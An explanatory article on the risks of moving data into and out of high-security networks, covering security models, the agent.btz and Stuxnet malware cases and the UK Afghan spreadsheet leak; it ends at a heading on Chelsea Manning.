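# Asymmetric risks of moving data into and out of high-security networks

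## Security domains and the two directions of transfer

To protect their most sensitive data, governments, armed forces and some companies keep it on computer networks separate from the internet and from their own everyday systems. The separation is never total, because people on the sensitive network need documents, software updates and outside data to do their work, and people elsewhere need some of what they produce. Data therefore crosses the boundary both ways, and the risks tend to differ by direction. Incoming data can carry malicious software, while outgoing data can reveal secrets.

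Suppose a defence ministry has two networks. The office network carries email and routine documents and connects to the internet. The secret network holds intelligence assessments, and only staff with the right clearance may use it. Analysts on the secret network want to bring in shipping data that anybody can download. They then want to send a short unclassified briefing to colleagues who have only the office network.

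### Domains and crossings

Each of the ministry's networks is a *security domain*, a system or group of systems that one organisation runs under one security policy. The policy sets how secret the information may be, who may see it and how staff must handle it. These terms follow *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency. Two networks with the same classification can be separate domains. In a shorter introduction, the Centre counts the secret networks of two organisations as separate domains. It also separates two secret networks inside one organisation if one is for Australian eyes only and the other holds material that the organisation may release to partners. Under this scheme, even the internet is a domain, although it has no defined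 policy.

When two domains are connected, the more trusted or sensitive one is the *high side* and the other is the *low side*. These labels are relative, so the ministry's office network is the low side when connected to the secret network and the high side when connected to the internet. A domain inside another domain is an *enclave*. It relies on the surrounding network for much of its security, so an attacker who takes over that network may get into the enclave as well.

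The ministry's two networks have no cable between them, a physical separation called an *air gap*. An *import* moves data from the low side to the high side, and an *export* moves it from the high side to the low side. Both terms describe the direction relative to the secret network.

If the ministry wants a permanent crossing, it needs a *cross-domain solution* (CDS), an assured system that controls what may pass between two security domains. "Assured" means that its builders and testers have good evidence that it behaves as intended, even when part of it fails. A CDS blocks everything by default and lets through only data that fit a policy written in advance. Unlike an ordinary network gateway, which mostly controls connections, a CDS also inspects the content. It ends the incoming network protocol at the boundary instead of routing the original traffic onward.

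The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that as data become more complex, it gets harder to be confident in the results of inspecting them, and the risks of both importing malware and leaking data rise. Designers therefore restrict the types of data that a CDS will accept. A fixed-format position report, for example, is much easier to check than a word-processor file with images and embedded objects.

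Many CDSs contain a *data diode*, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction but does not inspect the data's content. The US Department of Defense instruction *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) distinguishes transfer CDSs, which enforce policy on data moving between domains, from access CDSs, which let a person use several domains from one device without transferring data between them.

### Carrying data by hand

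Suppose an analyst copies the shipping data onto a USB stick at an office computer, then plugs the stick into a computer on the secret network. The analyst has imported the file, along with anything hidden in it. There is still no cable between the two networks, so the air gap looks intact on a network diagram.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats removable media as a temporary connection between systems, with the usual cross-domain risks. Carrying a software patch in or a briefing out on a USB stick or disc connects the two systems for as long as the transfer lasts.

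A temporary connection gives an attacker less to work on than a link that runs all day. But carrying data across on a memory stick skips the inspection that a cross-domain solution would perform: filtering the content, recording the transfer in detail and checking where the data came from. Unless the ministry adds those steps to its procedure, the stick may give an attacker a foothold on the secret network, with no control in between to detect it.

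An organisation that owns no cross-domain solution (CDS) still has a cross-domain problem if its staff carry memory sticks between networks. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a senior official must approve the use of removable media for cross-domain transfers, and any alternate approver must hold the rank of colonel or navy captain, or an equivalent grade. Only designated staff may make the transfers, and they must mark and account for the media.

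### What each direction puts at risk

Security engineers usually describe harm in terms of three properties:

- **Confidentiality:** only authorised people and systems can learn the information.
- **Integrity:** nobody changes information or systems without authority.
- **Availability:** authorised users can reach and use the systems when they need them.

The ministry's shipping data are public, so copying them onto the secret network discloses no secrets. But if the file contains malicious code, it could alter the assessments or the programs analysts use to write them, or stop the machines from working. An import mainly threatens the integrity and availability of the high side.

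An export mainly threatens confidentiality. Copying the briefing to the office network doesn't alter files or disrupt machines on the secret network, but if one paragraph came from a secret report, people without clearance can now read it. The office network has a low side of its own, so the leaked paragraph can spread further through any onward connection, such as one to the internet.

ASD's threat list begins with the same division. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls threats to the domains themselves "first-order", which sets them apart from attacks on the CDS (second-order) and on supporting systems such as logging and timekeeping (third-order). The first two first-order threats are these:

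1. Someone with access to the low side tries to get malicious content across to the high side, which threatens the high side's integrity or availability.
2. Someone with access to the high side lets data spill or leak onto the low side, which threatens the high side's confidentiality.

A further entry on the list covers attackers who send malware in so that it can send secrets out.

Both descriptions cover accidents as well as deliberate acts. An office worker can unknowingly pass on an infected file, and an analyst can attach the wrong document. The two threats differ in which side the person starts on. The external actors on ASD's list, such as state-sponsored groups, criminals and activists, typically start on the low side and try to reach the high side. The internal actors already have high-side access. They are careless users, administrators who misconfigure a system, and malicious or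 deceived insiders. A ministry that screens its own staff thoroughly has therefore done much to address the second threat but fairly little to address the first.

Neither direction carries only its main risk. An import can leak a little information if the boundary system sends replies or error messages back to the low side, so ASD wants a CDS to work opaquely and give low-side users no security-related feedback. An export can carry something harmful down to the office network, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre reminds designers that some threats come from the more trusted domain. Availability can suffer in either direction if an attacker disrupts the CDS. A CDS is also normally designed to block all traffic when it detects a fault, which protects confidentiality and integrity but leaves the analysts without their data.

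The idea of a "high" side is less clear when a network's sensitivity and trust don't line up. They do in the ministry, where the network with the most secrets is also the one whose contents matter most. The control network of a power station, however, may hold few secrets, yet nobody outside should be able to change its settings. Its owners might publish the temperature readings without harm, while a single bad import could be a disaster. According to ASD's guidance, the terms high side and low side fit best where confidentiality comes first, and trust and sensitivity may relate differently in critical infrastructure.

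### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists gave both concerns a formal shape in the 1970s, in work for the US Air Force at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, reported the first results of an attempt to describe a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". The model that grew out of this work deals in *subjects*, which are active (a program running on a user's behalf, say), and *objects*, which are passive containers of information such as files. Every subject and object has a security level. Two rules then govern access:

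- **No read up:** a subject may read an object only if the object's level is no higher than the subject's.
- **No write down:** a subject may write to an object only if the object's level is no lower than the subject's.

The first rule keeps people without clearance from reading secret files. The second guards against leaks through programs. If an analyst with full clearance runs a program that somebody has tampered with, the program runs at the secret level and may legitimately read secret files. Under the first rule alone, it could then copy what it read into an office file, and the secret would leak without any uncleared person opening a secret file. The ban on writing down prevents that copying. Together, the two rules let information move only upward in level, even when it is handled by programs that nobody has reason to trust.

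The Bell–LaPadula rules don't protect the accuracy of a secret file, and they even let an office-level program write to a secret file that it cannot read, since that counts as writing up. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba, addresses this gap. Biba assumes that the malicious alteration of crucial information can sometimes matter more than its disclosure. He defines a component as having integrity if one can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, and he calls improper modification *sabotage*.

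Sabotage can be direct or indirect. Biba compares the direct kind to an assault with a knife and the indirect kind to poison in the victim's food. In a computer, a direct attack overwrites a protected file, while an indirect attack corrupts something that a protected program will later read or run. In one of his examples, a logistics program calls a shared library routine to find the best route. If the routine has weaker protection than the program, an attacker can corrupt the routine instead.

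His *strict integrity policy* answers both kinds. Every subject and object gets an integrity level, and the rules invert Bell and LaPadula's:

- **No read down:** a subject may read an object only if the object's integrity level is no lower than the subject's.
- **No write up:** a subject may write to an object only if the object's integrity level is no higher than the subject's.

The ban on writing up prevents a subject from directly corrupting data of higher integrity, and the ban on reading down prevents it from being corrupted by data of lower integrity. A third rule prevents a subject from invoking another subject of higher integrity, since a low-integrity program could otherwise do its damage through a higher-integrity one.

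### The two models on two levels

The ministry example can be reduced to two levels, office and secret, with secret ranking higher for both secrecy and integrity. An import happens when a program on the secret side reads an office file or a program on the office side writes to a secret file. An export happens when a program on the secret side writes to an office file or a program on the office side reads a secret file.

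| Transfer | How it happens | Bell–LaPadula | Strict Biba | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Secret program reads office file (read down) | Permits | Forbids | Forbid |
| Import | Office program writes secret file (write up) | Permits | Forbids | Forbid |
| Export | Secret program writes office file (write down) | Forbids | Permits | Forbid |
| Export | Office program reads secret file (read up) | Forbids | Permits | Forbid |

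Under Bell–LaPadula alone, the analysts can import their shipping data but can never send the briefing to the office network. Strict Biba alone reverses this, so they can send any file out but bring none in. If a ministry enforces both models, its two networks cannot exchange files at all.

A chain of intermediaries does not get round this. Suppose a first program reads object *o*₁ and writes *o*₂, a second reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, and so on to a last object. The MITRE report has a short proof for the integrity side. At each step, no read down requires the program's level to be at or below that of the object it reads, and no write up requires the object it writes to be at or below the program:

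level(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ level(*s*ᵢ) ≤ level(*o*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the program at step *i*. Joining the steps together, the last object can stand no higher in integrity than the first. The Bell–LaPadula rules give the same chain with the inequalities reversed, so the last object can stand no lower in secrecy than the first. If one ordering serves for both properties, the last object must be at exactly the level of the first. Information stays on the level where it started, however many programs handle it.

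The result depends on that single ordering, and Biba did not assume one. He argued that people's trustworthiness hardly divides into two kinds, since someone an agency trusts to keep a secret is unlikely to sabotage the agency. Information, however, can need different levels of secrecy and integrity. His example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many users should be able to read but which emergency planners need to be correct. It should have a low secrecy level and a high integrity level. With separate labels, a file like this could move from the office network to the secret one without breaking any of the rules, because Bell–LaPadula allows data to move up in secrecy and the file's integrity is already high.

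This moves the difficulty from the transfer to the labelling, because somebody still has to decide whether a file from an internet-connected network should get a high integrity label. According to Biba, strict integrity holds only to the extent that people have assigned the levels properly.

### Transfers as controlled exceptions

With one ordering of levels for both models, every useful transfer breaks at least one rule. Importing the shipping data breaks Biba's, and exporting the briefing breaks Bell and LaPadula's. An organisation that wants a useful secret network has to permit exceptions, and its security depends on how tightly it controls them.

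The models leave some room for this. In Bell–LaPadula, a *trusted subject* is exempt from the ban on writing down, and a program that releases approved briefings would be a natural candidate. For integrity, the MITRE report describes two looser policies alongside the strict one. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read, and from then on it can write only at that level or below. Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable" in practice, because a program can lock itself out of files it needs, with no remedy except a restart. The *ring* policy keeps the ban on writing up but drops the ban on reading down. Programs may read data of any integrity level but must validate it themselves. The ministry's import of shipping data works much like this. A process on the secret side reads low-integrity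 data, and the outcome depends on how good its checks are.

On this view, the checks at the boundary are decisions about labels. Checking an import means deciding whether the file is sound enough to treat as high-integrity data, and checking an export means deciding whether it contains anything that needs the secret label. For exports, many organisations require reliable human review, in which a knowledgeable person must approve the release. Evidence for one decision helps little with the other. A virus scan doesn't show whether a paragraph is secret, and an expert on the paragraph's subject may not know that the file contains an exploit.

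Designers of real systems physically separate upward and downward transfers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects data moving up to pass through different security mechanisms from data moving down. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), a section of New Zealand's national information security manual, which is maintained by the GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, is stricter. It requires a two-way gateway between a secret network and a less classified one to have separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode and physically separate equipment. It also requires agencies to have designated people authorise all data leaving a security domain, and to log those data.

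## Malware and implants in transfers to the high side

The path from a low-security network to a high-security one has to keep out files that do harm after they arrive. Suppose an attacker hides hostile code in the ministry's shipping spreadsheet on the public website, and an analyst downloads the file and carries it to the secret network. For the attack to succeed, something on the secret network still has to trigger the code, and the code has to be able to do damage with the access it gets.

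### How a hostile file gets in and starts working

An attacker can use any route that staff use for ordinary work. Documents are an obvious choice, but a software update is more useful to the attacker because staff install it on purpose, often with administrator rights. A USB stick can carry hidden files alongside the one the analyst meant to copy. A data diode stops none of this, since it does not inspect content. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), the reason for using diodes is that they make it harder for an intruder to get in and take data out by the same path.

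Once the file has arrived, something must trigger the code inside it. One possible trigger is a flaw in the *parser*, the part of a program that reads a file and works out its structure. If a spreadsheet program uses a length written in the file without checking it and copies too many bytes into memory, the extra bytes can overwrite the program's data, and a skilled attacker can get the program to run them as instructions. The analyst sees only the spreadsheet opening, or perhaps the program crashing.

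Active content, such as a macro or script inside a document, can run without exploiting a software flaw because the program that opens the document is designed to run it. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) points out that many formats people think of as static can contain active content. Sometimes a user or an installer runs a hostile program directly.

The code then has the rights of the user or program that ran it. Besides altering assessments or stopping machines, it could copy itself across the secret network, or stay inactive for months as an *implant*, hidden code left on a system for later use. None of this requires a connection back to the attacker, but without one the attacker can't learn what the code found or send it new instructions, and so must plan the attack beforehand. Stealing data does require a way out, and attackers send in some malware specifically to carry data back.

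### agent.btz on US military networks

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through both unclassified and classified networks of the US military. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that somebody had put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn later told an audience in New York that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to a report on the website of the US Center for Homeland Defense and Security. Until then, Lynn said, the department had not thought that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

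The worm was an unsophisticated variant of SillyFDC, which copies itself from a removable drive to a computer and then to the next drive. It could start by itself because the Windows autorun feature launched programs on a drive as soon as someone plugged it in. The security company Symantec had rated SillyFDC a "very low" risk in 2007.

Even so, the Pentagon needed nearly 14 months to remove the malware. It banned thumb drives and similar media from November 2008 to February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the military's networks and still had no answer more than a month later. The episode helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

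Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service for the worm, but some of the officers who worked on the cleanup told Shachtman that they had never established this. In December 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed the worm to Russian intelligence services, according to Wikipedia's *2008 malware infection of the United States Department of Defense*.

It is also unclear whether any secrets got out. The worm could open a back door and send data to a remote server, but the military's secret and top secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet. The well-documented consequences are the cleanup, the media ban and the reorganisation, all of which the military would have faced even if no data had escaped.

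### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, and its likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. According to the February 2011 version of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the worm searched for Windows computers that engineers used to program *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery. When it found the right installation, it changed the code on the controllers and hid the changes.

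Nobody outside the operation has shown exactly how Stuxnet first got into the plant. Symantec suggests that an infected contractor or insider brought it in, probably on a removable drive, but calls this speculation. An analysis quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) also points to contractors, who were easier to infect than the plant and sooner or later carried their devices and USB sticks inside.

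Each copy of the worm stored a history of the computers it had passed through, which provides some firmer evidence. Using 3,280 samples, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections between June 2009 and May 2010, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran.

From March 2010 the worm exploited a flaw in how Windows processed shortcut files, which let code on a removable drive run automatically. Turning off autorun, the remedy for agent.btz, did not prevent this. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes how an older version instead infected the project archives of the engineers' programming software, so it spread in files of design data.

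Stuxnet could contact a command server when it had a connection. But its target computers were unlikely to have outbound internet access, so the attackers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. The sabotage could therefore work without any data leaving the network. Newer versions of the worm spread from machine to machine inside the local network.

Preparing the Stuxnet attack may have required data to leave the plant. The attackers needed the plant's design documents, and Symantec guessed that an insider or an earlier piece of malware had stolen them. The attackers would also have needed a copy of the equipment to test on, and Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have worked for six months. One-way attacks of this kind take a lot of preparation because the attackers can't correct them later.

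The worm also spread well beyond its target. By 29 September 2010, Symantec's monitoring showed about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

### The import sequence

To stop such files, an organisation has to check them before any machine on the secret network opens them. It can do this in a *staging area*, a separate zone that holds incoming data until they pass the checks. In the "diode sandwich", one layout described by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the zone lies between two diodes. Imported data enter it from the low side and leave to the high side, and nothing flows back.

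A single check would not be enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) for organisations whose attackers can find or obtain *zero-day* flaws, which have no patch yet, and chain several attacks together. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the NCSC's approach as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones. Taken together, Australian and New Zealand guidance suggests an import pipeline in roughly the following order.

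The ministry first checks that the shipping file comes from the expected website and that nobody changed it on the way. It can verify both if the publisher signs its files or supplies a *hash* (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) through a separate channel. These checks catch impostors and tampering in transit, but they don't catch changes an attacker made on the publisher's own server before the publisher signed or hashed the file.

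Next, the ministry limits the file types it accepts. Each format needs a parser on the secret side, and each parser may have flaws, so a shorter list gives attackers fewer potential flaws to exploit. GCSB requires New Zealand agencies to keep such a list for confidential, secret and top secret networks, and to block all executables and active content from entering them. The checker has to look inside each file, because anyone can rename a program to end in ".jpg". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* gives the same advice.

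Some files can get past even this restriction. A *polyglot* is valid in two formats at once, so the checker may accept it as a picture even though another program can run it. A hostile file can also be in a permitted format, such as a spreadsheet built to exploit the ministry's spreadsheet program.

Antivirus software then compares the file with signatures of known malware, and GCSB recommends using several different engines. Some organisations also open the file in a *detonation chamber*, an isolated machine, to watch what it does. Scanning is good at catching old and common malware, which is useful, since agent.btz was a variant of a worm that security companies already knew. It is much weaker against new malware. Stuxnet had existed for at least a year when the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda first reported it in June 2010.

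Conversion can remove an attack without recognising it. The ministry turns the spreadsheet into a plain text table, which keeps the ship names and positions but drops the macros, the embedded objects and any malformed structure aimed at the spreadsheet program. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers conversion more effective than detection where it is possible, because it preserves the business information while changing the bytes that carried it.

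If people need the original format, a *content disarm and reconstruction* tool can rebuild the file instead. It takes the file apart, drops whatever does not fit the format's specification and writes a clean copy. It has to do the same for every embedded file. Sanitisation, GCSB's term for removing only the suspicious parts of a file, is weaker than conversion.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) presents a small rebuilding tool called ImSan. It loads an image into Pillow, a widely used image library, and writes the picture to a new file without the metadata, which removes anything hidden before, after or between the parts of the image. But Pillow still has to parse the hostile file, and researchers reported two vulnerabilities in Pillow in 2022, so the paper recommends running ImSan in an isolated environment. Every converter has this weakness. Conversion moves the risk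 of opening the file from the secret network to a machine that the ministry can do without, and the Australian guidance suggests resetting that machine's filters between sessions. The paper left commercial rebuilding tools for future work, so it offers no evidence on how well they handle polyglots.

The converted file then has to match a *schema*, a written description of what the data should look like. For example, a latitude must be a number between −90 and 90, and a ship's name must stay within a set length and use only permitted characters. This check catches malformed content that got through the converter, and it works better after conversion because a plain table is much easier to describe than a spreadsheet. It doesn't verify that the ship was really there, so an attacker can mislead analysts with false positions in the correct format. Poisoned training data for AI systems passes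 this kind of check for the same reason.

Finally, files that fail the checks go into quarantine. So should files that the tools cannot inspect, such as encrypted files or archives designed to fill the checker's memory when unpacked. Under GCSB's rules, suspicious data stay blocked until a trusted person other than the sender has reviewed and approved them. Quarantine prevents users from clicking past a failed check, but it has no effect on files that pass every check.

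### What Australia requires for hand-carried imports

The full sequence suits a cross-domain solution, which can run it automatically. For files that people carry in by hand, the mandatory steps in Australia are fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), the relevant chapter of its *Information security manual* as updated in September 2026, has two controls for manual imports:

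- **ISM-0657:** staff must scan the data for malicious and active content.
- **ISM-1778:** staff must quarantine all data that fail security checks until someone has reviewed them and decided whether to release them.

Both apply at every level, from unclassified to top secret. ASD added the second in March 2022 because, according to the change history in *ISM-1778*, its earlier guidance had not covered what to do when a check failed.

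A third control required format checks on manual imports to secret and top secret systems until ASD withdrew it in December 2022, as the history in *ISM-0658* shows. The two remaining controls do not require conversion or schema checks either. Files that come through a gateway or CDS must also undergo content filtering under *ISM-0659*.

An analyst with a USB stick could therefore satisfy both manual-import controls with a scan, and new malware with no active content might well get through. The chapter also requires organisations to log every import and export and, on secret and top secret systems, to verify the logs in full at least once a month. That could expose a pattern of odd transfers, but only after the files are on the system.

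### Programs and updates

Rebuilding works for documents because their meaning does not depend on the exact bytes. A briefing keeps its meaning whether it is stored as a Word file, a PDF or plain text. But a program's behaviour depends directly on its instructions. A tool that strips out the active content leaves no program, and one that rewrites the file without changing what the program does preserves any malicious function too. Any change to the bytes would also break the vendor's signature.

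So an update can't get the same treatment as the shipping data. The New Zealand rules require agencies to block executables by default, so an update would have to come in as an exception. GCSB recommends an accountable process for blocked files that have a legitimate purpose.

The ministry decides whether to admit an update mostly based on where it came from. The vendor computes a hash of the update and signs the hash with a private key, and the ministry checks the signature with the matching public key. A successful check shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not show what the code does.

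Stuxnet exploited this gap. The attackers signed one of its drivers on 25 January 2010 with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. Verisign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it on 16 July, almost six months later. The next day the security company ESET identified another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to a second hardware firm, JMicron. Verisign revoked that certificate on 22 July. Symantec suspected that somebody had physically stolen the credentials, because the two companies had offices close together.

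Malware signed with a stolen key can remain trusted for longer on an isolated network, because the machines there will keep accepting the revoked certificate until someone brings in updated revocation data. An attacker can also get a valid signature without stealing a key, by inserting malicious code into a vendor's product before the vendor signs it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants patches for cross-domain systems to have an assured origin and to come from the most trusted domain available. An organisation can also test an update on an isolated machine first, which may reveal crude malware or an ordinary bug. But Stuxnet altered controllers only after it detected a particular industrial system, so its sabotage code would have stayed idle on a test machine without that equipment.

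### Why a human reader adds little

An expert who reads each file before it enters the secret network can miss an exploit, because a reader sees only what a program displays. The exploit sits in the structure of the file, in a wrong length field or a malformed object that never appears on the screen. Opening the file to read it may even trigger the exploit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the data become longer or arrive more often.

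A person can still notice that a file makes no sense, perhaps because nobody asked for it or the ship positions in it are absurd. GCSB lists manual inspection among its techniques for finding suspicious data, particularly in images and other rich content that an automated check could misjudge. Somebody also has to decide what happens to a quarantined file, and a malware analyst with the right tools can do that far better than a shipping analyst with a document viewer. For imports, human effort is therefore most useful on the doubtful cases, because reading every clean-looking file would take a lot of time and stop very little malware.

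The Australian manual reflects this difference to some extent. It requires a trustworthy source to review and authorise all data leaving secret and top secret systems, but requires human review of imports only when a check has failed.

### The cost of late patches

Every step in the sequence takes time, and delay is itself a security risk when the file is a patch. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixes. Unpatched machines are then exposed to a flaw that many people understand.

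Stuxnet shows both the value and the limits of importing patches. It used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, so prompt patching could not have stopped it from using them. A security magazine had published details of one of them, in the Windows print service, in April 2009, but Microsoft fixed it only in September 2010. The worm also spread through a flaw about two years old for which a patch already existed, and importing that patch would have closed one of the worm's routes into a network.

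Isolation makes patching somewhat less urgent, because an attacker must get a file across the boundary before they can exploit an unpatched flaw. But once malware reaches one unpatched machine, it can spread to all the others with the same flaw. The scanner in the staging area is also more likely to miss new malware if its signatures are weeks old. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among the reasons for its new guidance, so the time that patches can safely wait may be getting shorter.

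A ministry that waives the checks to save time loses its protection against a hostile update, so it is better to make the checked route faster. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the American military, announced such a step on 24 June 2025. It had received approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services inside Citadel, its platform for software development teams (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). The service moves data between an unclassified and a classified "software factory", an environment where teams build and test software. Previously, staff often had to burn the data onto CDs and carry them across.

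The main security gain for imports is consistency. A permanent service can apply the same filters and keep the same detailed records every time, which is hard to guarantee when people carry discs. It should also bring fixes to the classified side sooner, but a fast channel carries hostile code just as quickly, and a flaw in a shared service could expose every team that relies on it. DISA promises faster response times, but its announcement doesn't include transfer times, detection rates or a description of how the service inspects software. The case for the service as a defence against malware therefore rests on the general advantages of automated checks.

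## Spillage and exfiltration in transfers to the low side

*Spillage* occurs when someone accidentally moves sensitive data from a high-security network to a system that is not approved to hold them. *Exfiltration* is the deliberate, unauthorised removal of such data. An analyst who pastes a paragraph from a secret report into an unclassified briefing, having forgotten where it came from, has caused spillage. It would be exfiltration if the analyst did this so that an outside contact could read the paragraph, even though the two files may be identical.

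How well a check works depends partly on whether the leak is deliberate. An analyst who spills a paragraph by accident will often leave its SECRET marking in place, and software that searches outgoing files for that word has a good chance of finding it. If the software caught nine in ten accidents last year, it will probably do about as well next year, since people keep making the same sorts of mistakes. But that rate is little help in predicting how often the software would catch thieves, who can delete the marking before exporting the file. If they know about the check, the catch rate could be close to zero.

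An honest person may also send out stolen data without knowing it. Malware on the secret network could add the data to a briefing that an analyst is about to export for legitimate reasons. Vetting the analyst would not prevent this.

### Why a disclosure is hard to undo

After an infection, the ministry can disconnect its machines, wipe them and reinstall everything from clean copies. This can be slow and expensive, as it was for the Pentagon with agent.btz, but it can be completed.

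There is no equivalent for a leaked document. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and deleting one copy does not show the ministry how many others exist. People who have read it will also remember some of what it contained.

Some imports do permanent harm too. A worm like Stuxnet can break machinery, and reinstalling Windows does not repair it. An implant can also survive a disk wipe by hiding in *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and runs a device. If it has been there for months, the backups may also be infected, and the ministry may not know which is the last clean copy. By then people may have acted on records that the implant altered.

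Some leaked information, however, loses its value. A ship's planned route, for example, matters much less after the voyage. Whether the ministry can recover from a disclosure depends largely on whether it can change what leaked. A leaked password is useless once its owner changes it. Replacing a leaked encryption key protects future messages, although an adversary who recorded old ones may now be able to read them. But an informant can't easily take on a new identity, so a leaked name can stay dangerous for decades.

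### How sensitive content leaves unnoticed

The simplest cause of spillage is a wrong or missing marking. An author may forget to label a new document or copy a paragraph without the heading that gave its classification. Boundary software that relies on the label will not catch the mistake.

Files also contain information that people don't normally see. *Metadata* are data about the file itself, such as who wrote it, when they edited it or where they took a photograph. In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq as a Word file, and the file's revision log named officials who had worked on it. Word processors can keep deleted passages as tracked changes so that a co-author can restore them. A hidden spreadsheet row is still in the file, and a chart pasted into a briefing can embed the whole workbook.

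Redaction fails in a similar way when somebody draws a black box over a sentence in a PDF and leaves the words underneath. In 2005 the US-led command in Iraq published its report on the shooting of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, with the classified passages blacked out. Readers recovered them by copying the text into another program. To redact safely, the editor has to delete the words from the file.

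*Aggregation* is harder to deal with, because every item may be harmless by itself. Suppose the ministry's analysts regularly ask the office network for public data on particular ships. Anybody can look up each ship, but a year of requests could show which ships the ministry is watching. Something similar happened when the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes in November 2017. The combined routes outlined military bases in places where few other people used the app.

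A filter that examines one file at a time can't detect files that deserve a higher classification only in combination. To catch them, the ministry would have to compare each export with everything it had released before, and preferably with what outsiders could learn elsewhere. With good records it can check its own past releases, but it can only guess at what outsiders could learn.

### The Afghan spreadsheet

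On 22 February 2022 an official in the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the department. It listed Afghans who had applied to resettle in Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) that the official thought the file held less data. In fact it had 33,345 lines covering about 18,700 applicants, with names, contact details and sometimes information about relatives.

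In the UK's Afghan data leak, an official meant to send details of about 150 applicants and did not realise that the rest were in hidden rows, according to Arab News' *'Chaotic' UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*. AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) summarises the parliamentary inquiry into the leak, the Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026). The official apparently did not know that a spreadsheet could contain hidden rows.

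The MoD learned of the leak almost 18 months later, on 14 August 2023, after somebody posted details of ten people from the file on Facebook. It asked Facebook to remove the posts but could no longer control who had the file. On 1 September the High Court granted a super-injunction, which banned anyone from disclosing the leak or the order itself. The court lifted it on 15 July 2025, and the Defence Secretary told Parliament about the leak the same day.

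In the meantime the government had set up a secret resettlement scheme for people the leak had put at highest risk. According to the National Audit Office, the MoD estimated that 7,355 people were eligible as a direct result of the leak, at a cost of around £850 million. AfghanEvac says the auditors did not have enough evidence to be confident in the cost figure.

It is still unclear how much danger the leak created. A review for the MoD by Paul Rimmer, a retired senior civil servant, concluded in June 2025 that the Taliban were unlikely to target people merely for being on the list. The review also considered it plausible that the data had not spread as far as officials first feared. The Defence Committee received more evidence against these findings and declined to treat the review as conclusive. Much of the cost of a disclosure can come from such uncertainty, because the data's owner has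 to protect people without knowing who has the file.

The unit handling the applications had kept them in spreadsheets on SharePoint, a Microsoft file-sharing service. The unit got a purpose-built casework system in May 2022, after the email but more than a year before anyone discovered the leak, so the system was not a response to it. Since 2023 the MoD has added tools that label sensitive data and rules that block certain emails, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025), a summary of a letter from the department's top civil servant. Langford reports in *MOD outlines reforms after Afghan data breach* that the unit also restricted access to its shared sites, reviewed its old data and email accounts, and appointed a chief information officer in October 2024.

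Defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs in May 2026 that new IT systems would make it impossible to send entire datasets out of the MoD's systems (Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). If the systems work as he described, they are a better remedy than more guidance, because they don't depend on an official noticing a hidden row. Central government had told staff since June 2021, eight months before the email, to check spreadsheets for hidden tabs, columns and rows. The MoD has also made data protection training mandatory, but average completion was 68% for military personnel and 80% for civil servants, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (April 2026).

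David Williams, who wrote the 2025 letter, described the leak as a one-off action made easier by a lack of suitable systems. EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach* quotes the committee calling it "a foreseeable systemic failure". Both blamed the tools in part, but the unit's record fits the committee's view better. The unit had already exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants in September 2021. The MoD counted 49 data breaches there between 2021 and 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the data protection regulator.

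### Chelsea Manning's discs

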